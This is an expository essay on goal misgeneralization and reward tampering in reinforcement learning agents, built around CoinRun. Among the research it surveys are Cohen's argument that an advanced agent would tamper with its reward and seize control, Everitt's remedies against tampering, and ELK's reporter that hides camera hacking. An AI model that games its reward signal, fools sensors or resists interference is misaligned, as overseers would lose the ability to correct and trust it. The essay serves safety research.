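An observer can be as uncertain about an agent's world model as about its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict what an agent will do after a distribution shift. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In their main example, the observer also knows the agent's goal.

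The example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. Two of the types have Z = 1, where Z is a measure of blood pressure, and the other three have Z = 0. In training, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The hospital then wants to use the AI on patients whose blood pressure another drug has set to Z = 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observable in training but disagree about these patients:

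| Share of patients for whom the treatment works | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After do(Z = 1), first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After do(Z = 1), second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, even though both would behave identically in training. The models can disagree because 60% of patients normally have Z = 0, and training never shows how those patients would respond if they had Z = 1.

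Sometimes an observer can still rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the agent sees nothing about the patient before deciding, the observer can be sure that it will not choose treatment d* after do(Z = z) if another treatment d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z)

Here Y = 1 means the treatment worked, and the subscripts show which treatment patients received. The left side assumes treatment d fails for every patient whose response to Z = z is unknown, and the right side assumes d* works for all of them. If the left side is still larger, d is the better treatment in every model that fits the data. In the example, treatment 1 gives 0.4 on the left, while treatment 0 gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 on the right, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0.

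The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training. If 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and the treatments worked for 90% and 30% of them, the left side would be 0.81 and the right side 0.37. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin is almost never in the middle of a level during training, so the left side is close to 0, the right side is close to 1, and the observer can rule out almost nothing. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision if they know only that some mechanism will change, but not how.

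They then drop the assumption that the observer knows the goal. The AI may be maximizing its own measure of health, Y\*, which agrees with Y in at least a share α of the cases where the treatment worked. Let Δ be the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 after the shift, by the AI's own lights. With a known goal, Δ is at least −0.4. With a proxy goal, the bound becomes

Δ ≥ α · P₁(Y = 1, Z = 1) − 1

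For α = 0.9 this is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. The corresponding bound on treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 falls from −0.8 to −0.82. If α = 0, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value, so the observer has learned nothing. Even at α = 1, the bound on Δ is only −0.6, because the AI might also value outcomes that doctors count as failures.

This result is modestly hopeful, since an observer who knows how closely a proxy tracked the intended outcome can still predict something about behaviour after a shift. But the observer needs a source for α. Someone watching a CoinRun agent in training would see perfect agreement between the wall and the coin, and this agreement causes the problem.

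### When a better model makes things worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that improving an agent's world model can do harm. They describe an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the next state, and a learned reward model, which scores predicted states. PlaNet, a 2018 agent of this kind, generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards. A better transition model should reduce failures of competence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will use its better predictions to pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

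Suppose the reward model favours the wall, and the coin is now placed at random in one of the nine other columns. If the agent reaches the wall with probability q and otherwise ends up in one of the other columns at random, its chance of getting the coin is (1 − q)/9. An agent that always reaches the wall therefore never gets the coin, while one that misses the wall nine times out of ten gets it in 10% of levels.

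Ngo and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it depends on how the agent works. Many agents have no separate reward model, and in those that do, a better representation might improve both the world model and the reward model. A reward model that received the coin and the wall as separate inputs could learn the right rule from a few levels where the coin is away from the wall, but in levels where the coin is at the wall, it would fit the data equally well with either input.

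### Listing the rival goals and testing them

Defenders of the causal approach have a good reply, which is that a causal model makes the rival goals explicit even though it does not select among them. A researcher who has variables for the coin, the wall, the last ledge and the last monster can list candidate goals such as "stop at the coin" and "stop at the wall", whereas pixels and a trained network alone provide no obvious list. The researcher can then use the causal model to find interventions under which these goals would require different actions. A single level with each object in its own column would distinguish all four goals, provided the agent reliably reaches its target.

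The agent could use the same list to decide when to ask for help. Suppose it is built to pursue whichever goal its designers intended, and it considers the coin and the wall equally likely. If the two are in different columns, either choice has a 50% chance of being wrong, so an answer from a person is worth up to 0.5. If they are in the same column, an answer has no immediate value. The agent needs separate variables for the coin and the wall to notice when they are in different columns, but it does not need to know in advance which one is the intended goal.

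This reply is strong where designers can build the test levels, though the list may be too short. An agent might go to the coin when it is on screen and to the wall otherwise, and it would pass every test with a visible coin. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, so with four possible targets there are 4⁸ = 65,536 goals of this kind. Eight well-chosen levels, one for each combination, would separate them, but 20 conditions would require more than a million. Tests also provide no information about a feature that the representation has merged with another, as can happen to the coin and the wall in ordinary training.

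The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun didn't need a causal representation in the agent to run this kind of test, because they could see that the coin and the wall always appeared together. A learned causal representation would be most useful in environments where nobody has noticed such a pattern.

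## Causes of the reward signal and the goal that was intended

Designers might try to build an agent that pursues whatever causes its reward, without listing rival goals. In CoinRun, this rule would rule out the end wall as a goal, because moving the wall does not change the reward. But CoinRun computes its reward directly from the game's record of the agent and the coin. Outside a game, a sensor or a person usually has to measure the outcome first, and the measurement is also a cause of the reward.

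### From the outcome to the recorded reward

For example, a robot may have to pick up a coin in a real room. A camera films its gripper, and a program records a reward of 1 whenever the image shows the coin in the gripper.

```
robot's action  ->  coin in gripper  ->  camera picture  ->  recorded reward
      |                                        ^
      +----------------------------------------+
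```

The lower arrow is there because the robot can also change the picture directly, for example by holding a photograph in front of the lens. Let H = 1 mean that the coin is in the gripper, O = 1 that the picture shows it there, and R the recorded reward. Then

P(R = 1 | do(H = 1), do(O = 0)) = 0

P(R = 1 | do(H = 0), do(O = 1)) = 1

The coin causes the reward, but only through the picture. If the picture stays the same, moving the coin does not change the reward. An agent that correctly identified the nearest cause of its reward would therefore identify the picture. If the reward instead came from a person who watched the robot and pressed a button, the nearest cause would be the button press.

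Ordinary measurement errors are also evidence that the reward depends on the picture rather than the coin. If the camera misreads one attempt in 100, the rule "reward follows the coin" mispredicts about 10 attempts in 1,000, while "reward follows the picture" mispredicts none. More varied training helped in CoinRun, but it does not help here. Even if the designers separate the coin from the picture, the reward still depends on the picture, because the program that computes it has no other input. The designers could correct the record by hand, but they would then be using their own judgement as the measurement.

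A robot that holds a photograph of the coin up to the camera is reward hacking, because it gets a high recorded reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured. The behaviour can still begin as goal misgeneralization. If the robot's arm was too short to reach the lens in training, every reward was correct, but the robot could have learned the proxy goal "make the picture show the coin". The designers might not find out until they fit a longer arm.

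### An experiment to tell the two apart

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give an example in which a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the distal hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box, or by the proximal hypothesis, that it is the number the camera sees. They argue that an advanced agent would have a reason to find out which of these its reward depends on.

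The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. If the box shows 0.7, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.7 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The reward will be 1. No observation can refute the proximal hypothesis, since every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

Whether the test is worth its cost depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and normally earns 0.7 per step. If the distal hypothesis is true, a step spent on the test earns nothing at worst, a loss of 0.7. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can earn 1 in that step and every later one, a gain of 0.3 each time. Over n steps, the expected gain is at least

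0.1 × 0.3n − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.03n − 0.63

This is positive for any agent that plans more than 21 steps ahead.

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions and considers how each might fail:

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | an agent that earns reward without modelling its source |
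| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | an agent that stays close to imitating people |
| It has no strong bias against the proximal hypothesis | a chess program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | an agent that plans only a few steps ahead or no longer sees its rewards |
| It can probably achieve whatever no theoretical argument rules out | an agent in a sealed room with its operator |
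| It can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | an agent no more capable than a brilliant person |

The third assumption matters most for causal representations. For the chess program, "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler theory than one that includes a computer, a memory cell and a simulated game. An agent that works in the real world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. A causal model with separate variables for the coin and the camera would make that hypothesis easier to state, and the agent could use the model to work out how to test it.

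Some critics deny that a trained agent would aim for reward at all, pointing out that people learn partly from dopamine but mostly don't try to maximize it. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives that did not come from reward. Cohen adds that an agent that gets only 50 tries at each unfamiliar video game cannot do well without working out what produces the score. This is a good argument that capable agents must use reward as information, but a weaker one that they would pursue reward for its own sake, because a player can study the score to learn how to win. The CoinRun agent slightly supports the critics, since it ran past the coin and lost the reward. But it was a simple agent, and Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world.

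Cohen concludes that an agent for which all six assumptions hold would cause everyone to die, because it would take control of anything people might use to interfere with its reward. The assumptions support this conclusion less well than they support the claim that the agent would tamper with its reward signal. The conclusion also requires that spending more resources on protecting the signal remain worthwhile for the agent.

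An agent that can no longer see its rewards cannot run the test. Cohen expects it to pursue a weighted average of the two goals. It would put the paper in front of the camera and guard it, and also try to raise the number on the box. Cohen considers this design potentially safe, though such an agent can learn little more about what its designers want.

### Incentives in a causal influence diagram

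Designers can look for incentives to tamper before they build an agent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) do this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using causal influence diagrams with the agent's rewards as the utility. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. A variable can therefore be the target of such a goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The robot's camera picture lies on such a path, but the wall in CoinRun does not, because the agent cannot move it.

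A path is necessary for an incentive but does not prove that one exists, because a mechanism may barely depend on one of its inputs. A variable may also affect reward only by informing the agent's later actions. In that case, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative, as when a robot wipes a lens it uses to navigate.

Their main example is a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

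R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward values are θ_d = 1 for diamonds and θ_r = −1 for rocks. The agent's initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the function, while two other squares each flip one of the values between −1 and 1. A standard agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything. It observes a reward of 3 when the goal area holds one diamond and two rocks, although the intended reward is −1.

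One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans with the reward function it has now:

```
standard agent:          maximize the sum of R(state at t; θ at t)
current-function agent:  maximize the sum of R(state at t; θ now)
```

Changing θ tomorrow then adds nothing to the value of a plan today. But an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour still has a reason to protect its current one. In the grid world, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A second version of the agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, even if θ changes. It has no reason to avoid the user or flip the values, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

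Another remedy treats feedback as evidence about an intended reward that the agent cannot change. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had already proposed using the reward signal this way, to learn a utility function. In the grid world, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. The designers have to specify how feedback depends on the intended reward, because the intended reward never appears in the data. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent may also have a strong enough incentive to get information that it interrogates the user by force.

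A third design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Cohen, who rejects most proposals for safe agents, considers this one promising.

These remedies apply to an agent that pursues the objective its designers wrote down. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that a trained network learns a different one. If it does, as the CoinRun agent did, a diagram based on the designers' objective can omit incentives that the trained agent has.

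### Rewarding what the agent believes

An agent that judges plans with its current reward function can still tamper with the function's input. In a second grid world, the agent sees only four squares and can tape pictures of diamonds over its view. The unchanged reward function then counts four diamonds that don't exist.

Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the diamonds instead of to what it sees. An agent that has taped a picture over its view can still remember where the real diamonds are, and it needs that information to predict what it will see once the picture comes off. The remedy works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The reward function must also decode the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could seek out beliefs that the function decodes wrongly.

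Cohen objects that this would require designers to write a perfect world model by hand. That seems too strong, because Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its predictive model. But the parts of a learned model are not labeled, so somebody has to find the part that represents diamonds.

Wentworth (2020) explains why this is hard in *The Pointers Problem*, which treats a person as an agent who chooses actions using a causal model of the world. The person's values are mostly a function of latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. For example, people want others to be happy, not merely to look happy, including strangers whose happiness they will never learn about.

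Suppose an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a massacre. The person gives a low rank to the worlds where mass graves appear in the news but overlooks the massacre in the others. The AI may conclude that people prefer massacres that stay out of the news. The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but would then have to predict all their consequences.

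The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Some latent variables have no counterpart. For example, a person might value the happiness of ghosts, which an accurate model would not include. An AI that adopted the person's model would make the person's mistakes, but an AI with a better model might have no variable that matches what the person cares about. Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree", because trees share a pattern that helps predict things about other trees, so even an alien would probably notice it.

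Causal representation learning could make the intended goal easier to find if it reliably produced one variable for each thing that people care about. Designers would still have to identify the right variable, and they would also need a goal whose achievement makes some observable difference. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the problem with giving different rewards to states that no experiment can tell apart, and suggests defining states by their observable consequences. Under that definition, a goal could still include the happiness of a distant stranger, because someone could observe its effects even if nobody ever does.

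### The reporter that answers as a person would

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studies a version of the same problem. Its announcement *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), starts from a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner then searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras, and the network may contain the information that this tampering occurs.

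To extract this information, designers could train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would supply the correct answers for situations they understand. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's own variable for the diamond and reports its value. A human simulator, as *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it, translates only the observations and infers the rest as a person would.

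| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty stand | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

The two reporters give different answers only in the third case, so both fit the training data, just as the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the wall both did in CoinRun. But CoinRun's designers could always see where the coin was. People who look at the hacked picture will answer "yes", and if their answer goes into the training data, the direct translator will be penalized for answering "no". Extra cameras would make the theft harder to hide, but a plan that fools all of them would produce the same error.

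In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center gave an honourable mention to a strategy that rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. It uses pairs of cases like the first and third, where the camera shows the same thing in both, so a human simulator has to give the same answers. This would count against a pure human simulator, but it would not guarantee honesty, because a reporter could change its answers according to some other hidden detail, such as whether the thief wore gloves.

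A causal world model would not determine which reporter training produces. Even if the predictor had a clear variable for the diamond, training could still produce a reporter that bases its answers on the predicted picture instead.

### What designers gain from the diagram

The best defense of causal methods is that they make this failure visible. Anyone who draws the robot's causal diagram will see two arrows into the camera picture and can ask what stops the robot from using the wrong one. The forum series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* treats incentives, misspecified goals and generalization as causal questions.

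Everitt and colleagues' argument about current-function agents requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. Careful modelling can reveal this condition, which is easy to overlook and can fail. For example, if other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The diagrams also suggest repairs. Nearly all the designs that Everitt and colleagues recommend take a sensitive variable off the path from action to reward, either by using the variable's current version to judge future situations or by replacing it with a hidden variable that the agent cannot influence. An agent that uses the current version can end up working against its own earlier plans when the variable changes. Hidden variables are harder to specify and take more computation. Everitt and colleagues prefer such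 designs to blocking access to the reward system, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most barriers.

A causal diagram includes only the paths its designer thought to draw. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without going anywhere. A designer who did not know about the bug could leave out the arrow from the car's actions to the GPS error, and the diagram would then wrongly show no incentive to exploit the bug. The designs also still needed practical algorithms and tests in environments where an agent can tamper.

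In this reply, it is the designers who have the causal knowledge. They could use a diagram to choose a safer objective for an ordinary neural network. Giving an agent a causal model of its own camera, however, would mainly make it better at predicting the effect of putting a photograph in front of the lens.

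## Representations that keep only what is invariant or relevant to reward

A person who draws a causal diagram for CoinRun chooses to give the coin and the wall separate variables, but a network that learns from pixels isn't given any variables. Several methods in deep reinforcement learning are designed to make the network keep only the features that matter for reward. Some look for features that have the same relation to reward in every training environment. Others use bisimulation, which treats two situations as alike if they give the same reward and lead to situations that are again alike. Both kinds of method should discard the scenery behind a level, but the end wall is harder to discard because it coincided with the reward throughout training.

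### Testing every set of features for invariance

The use of invariance to find causes comes from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that, in a causal model, the distribution of a variable Y given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable other than Y. The distribution of Y given a set of features that omits a direct cause, or includes an effect of Y, often changes under such interventions.

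Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, where an environment is a batch of data collected under one set of conditions. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the features that appear in every subset that passed.

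A fast version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every feature the method returns is a direct cause. This is because the method returns the intersection of the subsets that pass, which cannot contain anything outside the true set of causes if that set passes. The method doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments, but it does assume that nothing intervened on Y itself. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and the features.

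The method is slow because even 20 features have more than a million subsets. It may also return only some of the causes, or none.

In the coin and wall example, the method returns neither feature. Let Y be the reward, and let the two features be "the agent stops at the coin" and "the agent stops at the wall". The coin is always at the wall, so the two features always have the same value. The second environment has fewer monsters than the first, so the agent reaches the end in 90% of levels instead of 50%. An agent that dies on the way earns no reward.

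| Features used | Chance of reward, first environment | Chance of reward, second environment | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.9 | no |
| {coin} | 1 at the coin, otherwise 0 | the same | yes |
| {wall} | 1 at the wall, otherwise 0 | the same | yes |
| {coin, wall} | 1 at both, otherwise 0 | the same | yes |

No feature appears in all three subsets that pass, so their intersection is empty and the method abstains. Abstaining is correct here because the data do not favour either feature. An ordinary learner would settle on the coin, the wall or a mixture without warning. Abstaining doesn't give the agent a goal, but it could prompt the designers to collect levels in which the coin is away from the wall.

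Suppose they now place the coin at random in 2% of the levels in the second environment. If the agent ran to the wall 1,000 times in each environment, about 18 runs would go unrewarded, all in the second. If the two environments had the same failure rate, the chance of all 18 falling in the second would be less than 1 in 260,000. So {wall} fails the test, {coin} and {coin, wall} still pass, and the method returns the coin. A statistical test can therefore detect a difference too small to affect average reward much, which is probably the best argument for looking for invariance.

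The argument depends on how the designers group the levels. If both environments have random coins in 2% of levels, stopping at the wall fails equally often in each, and {wall} passes again. The method then abstains again, although training only for predictive accuracy would now favor the coin, because it predicts the reward every time.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of features, which pixels do not provide. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to learn the features as well. In its example, a classifier must tell cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but differs between countries, so the classifier should ignore it.

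Their method trains a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a predictor w that uses those features:

```
minimize:     the sum over environments e of  error_e(w ∘ Φ)
subject to:   in every environment e, no other predictor
              on top of Φ has a lower error than w
```

The constraint is hard to enforce directly, since checking it requires solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. In the practical version, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is just a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

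```
minimize:  the sum over e of  [ error_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of error_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]
```

If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the training objective adds a penalty. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

A small example shows what the constraint excludes. Suppose X₁ causes Y with random noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂ with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is

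X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1)

The best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20, so no single pair is best in both environments. If the representation keeps only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both. An ordinary learner relies mostly on X₂, the effect, because it predicts better in training, so the learner's predictions will be badly wrong if someone later sets X₂ from outside.

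Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
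| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The method succeeded against a proxy that was more predictive in training than the intended feature, but this depended on the gap between 80% and 90%. If colour had matched the label in every training image, it would have been invariant and more accurate than the digit, and the method would have favoured it. With the coin always at the wall, either feature satisfies the constraint with zero error. Invariant risk minimization has no intersection step, so it would not abstain, and the network would use whichever feature was easier to learn.

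### How many environments are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes when invariant risk minimization succeeds, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In the paper's model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while d others have a relation that varies by environment. If the input mixes these features linearly and the representation is also linear, the method finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer environments, its best solution relies on the d varying features and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

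This is because the learner can combine the d unstable features into one by choosing d weights, and the combination looks invariant if the weights satisfy one equation per environment. With d or fewer environments, a solution normally exists. So if ten aspects of a level's design correlate with the coin to varying degrees, designers would need eleven environments. Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments to be enough in their experiments, which fits the threshold for the coloured digits, where colour was the only unstable feature.

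Even this guarantee no longer holds when representations are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those of a training environment, and all the features everywhere else. It is almost indistinguishable from the invariant predictor in training, but in a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor. Its accuracy can be close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse there. Adding training environments helps only if they roughly cover the situations the system will meet later, and in that case ordinary training should work about as well.

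This result shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The practical penalty has a separate flaw. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a problem with two binary features in which two environments are enough to determine every invariant predictor. A version of the method still fails on this problem because its criterion for invariance differs from the original definition.

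### Block MDPs and the ancestors of reward

An agent also needs features that matter only for later rewards. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the current reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future rewards also depend on their velocities. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, therefore look for all the causal ancestors of reward.

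A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a block MDP, the agent sees only an observation of the state, and each observation belongs to exactly one state. The training and test environments share states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in how states look, as when the wallpaper changes in a kitchen where a robot washes dishes. Zhang and colleagues also assume that observed variables influence each other only from one time step to the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

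Under these assumptions, they prove that the causal ancestors of reward are enough to predict rewards in every environment of the family. When the variables are given and the relations are linear, their algorithm finds these ancestors by applying invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each cause it finds, and so on until it finds no new ones. In a test with three variables and three training environments, it kept the two ancestors of reward and dropped the third variable. When the researchers set the third variable to new values, a predictor trained on the selected two made no additional error, while the error of one trained on all three grew without limit.

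For images, the method uses an encoder, a neural network that divides each observation into a shared part and a part specific to the environment. The model learns to predict the next observation from both parts and the reward from the shared part. A classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared part, and training adjusts the encoder to make the classifier fail. On Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, the method needed only two training environments with different background colours to predict better on new colours than a model trained on the pooled data. With only one environment, it could not identify which features were stable. Invariant risk minimization improved very slowly and was hard to tune.

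They also tested the approach on a spurious feature. In a cart-and-pole task, the agent saw a noisy version of the true state alongside noise-free copies multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The lack of noise encouraged the agent to rely on the copies. When the multiplier became 3, performance fell much less for the agent trained with their method than for one trained on the pooled data.

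The theorem covers familiar states that look different. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is a new state, so the theorem doesn't cover what the agent will do there. Designers could add a training environment with moved coins, but a coin away from the wall would reveal which environment the level came from. Training against the classifier might therefore push the encoder to discard the coin's position, even though the encoder needs that position to predict reward.

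### Bisimulation and why it discards scenery

Bisimulation does not need several environments. It compares two states by the rewards they give and the states they lead to:

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W(P(s), P(t); d)

Here r is the reward under the agent's policy, P(s) is the distribution of the next state after s, and γ is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive, so two states have distance zero only if their rewards match now and at every later step.

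Two frames can show a robot in the same posture with different videos playing behind it. If D is the largest distance between any two such frames, then D ≤ 0 + γD, because the rewards are equal and the next frames again differ only in the background. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0. A representation that preserves these distances must give both frames the same code. The argument assumes that the robot acts the same way in both frames, so it can fail for a policy that reacts to the video.

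Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control. It repeats the following steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into a code z, a list of numbers, and the policy chooses an action from the code.
2. The agent stores the image, action, reward and next image.
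3. The algorithm draws a batch of stored examples and pairs each with another at random.
4. It trains the policy on the batch.
5. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss below for each pair (i, j).
6. It trains a dynamics model, P̂, to predict the next code from the current code and action.

loss = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to calculate here because the dynamics model predicts Gaussian distributions. If two codes are 3 apart, their rewards differ by 0.5, their predicted next codes are 2 apart, and γ = 0.9, then the target distance is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. The loss is (3 − 2.3)² = 0.49, and training moves the codes closer together.

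Zhang and colleagues tested Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles or natural videos. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns to reconstruct the image generally did best. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives, and an agent trained only with the circles could also handle the videos. In a photorealistic highway simulator, DBC drove 179 metres on average, against 123 for soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned directly from the images. DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next output, averaged 107 metres but crashed less violently. These driving results come from three training runs per method.

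### When the coin and the wall give the same distances

Zhang and colleagues also prove that grouping states by the exact bisimulation metric keeps only the causal ancestors of reward. Applied to every possible CoinRun level, the metric would preserve the coin's position, but an agent estimates the metric from the levels it plays, where the wall can predict reward in place of the coin.

Suppose the agent runs right and earns 1 when it reaches the coin, which ends the level. If it is k steps from the coin in one situation and j ≠ k steps in another, the formula gives a distance of γᵏ + γʲ between the two situations. For k = 2, j = 5 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40. In training the wall is exactly as far away as the coin, so an encoder that records only the number of steps to the wall can reproduce all these distances. If the coin is later two steps ahead and the wall five, the encoder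 gives this situation the same code as a training situation five steps from the coin. The distance between their codes is then 0 instead of 1.40, an error that nothing in training could have revealed.

The two features differ only in situations that have zero probability in training. Training the encoder to keep only what matters for reward could even make things worse, because once the representation contains the wall's position, the coin's position is redundant and the encoder may drop it. If the designers later noticed the error and trained a new policy on the same fixed encoder, that policy might have no way to find the coin.

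Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such a limit in a representation they trained for walking. It also worked for standing and running, but they expect that it would not work for picking up objects, because objects did not affect the walking reward. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise finds that bisimulation is well suited to a known reward but less suited to tasks that may change. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) leaves out the reward term and compares states by how they develop under the agent's policy. That might preserve more of what the agent can control, but it would do little to preserve information about a coin that neither moves nor blocks the agent's path.

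### Comparing states by the best action

Rewards can also be a poor guide to which states call for the same behaviour. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study a game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. Two states equally far from the start can have the same bisimulation code even if the obstacles are in different places and only one of the states calls for a jump. Their policy similarity metric replaces the difference in reward with the difference between the best policies:

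d(s, t) = difference between π\*(s) and π\*(t) + γ · W(P(s), P(t); d)

States are now close if the best actions agree, both immediately and later on. Agarwal and colleagues trained an encoder to give such states similar codes, using 18 of 286 combinations of obstacle position and floor height. They then counted how many of the other combinations the agent solved. The figures below are for agents that also trained on images with randomly altered textures:

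| Training combinations | Altered images only | With bisimulation | With policy similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread widely | 50.7% | 41.4% | 87.0% |
| Close together | 33.7% | 17.4% | 52.4% |
| Random | 71.3% | 33.4% | 83.4% |

Bisimulation did worse than using no metric. Policy similarity did much better, though when the training combinations were close together, the agent succeeded mostly near the ones it had seen. Policy similarity was also tested on a linear control task with two training environments, where some features were spuriously correlated with the best action. Grouping states by policy similarity led to near-optimal control when those features changed, while the other methods did very badly.

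Calculating the metric requires good policies for the training levels. If the coin is always at the wall, the best action is to run to the end whether the goal is the coin or the wall, so the metric can't distinguish the two goals. Adding levels with moved coins would distinguish them, provided the policies are good on those levels. For harder tasks, Agarwal and colleagues used policies that an agent had already learned. If that agent had learned to seek the wall, the metric would group the levels with moved coins by the direction of the wall and pass the mistake on to the new representation.

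### What explained the gains

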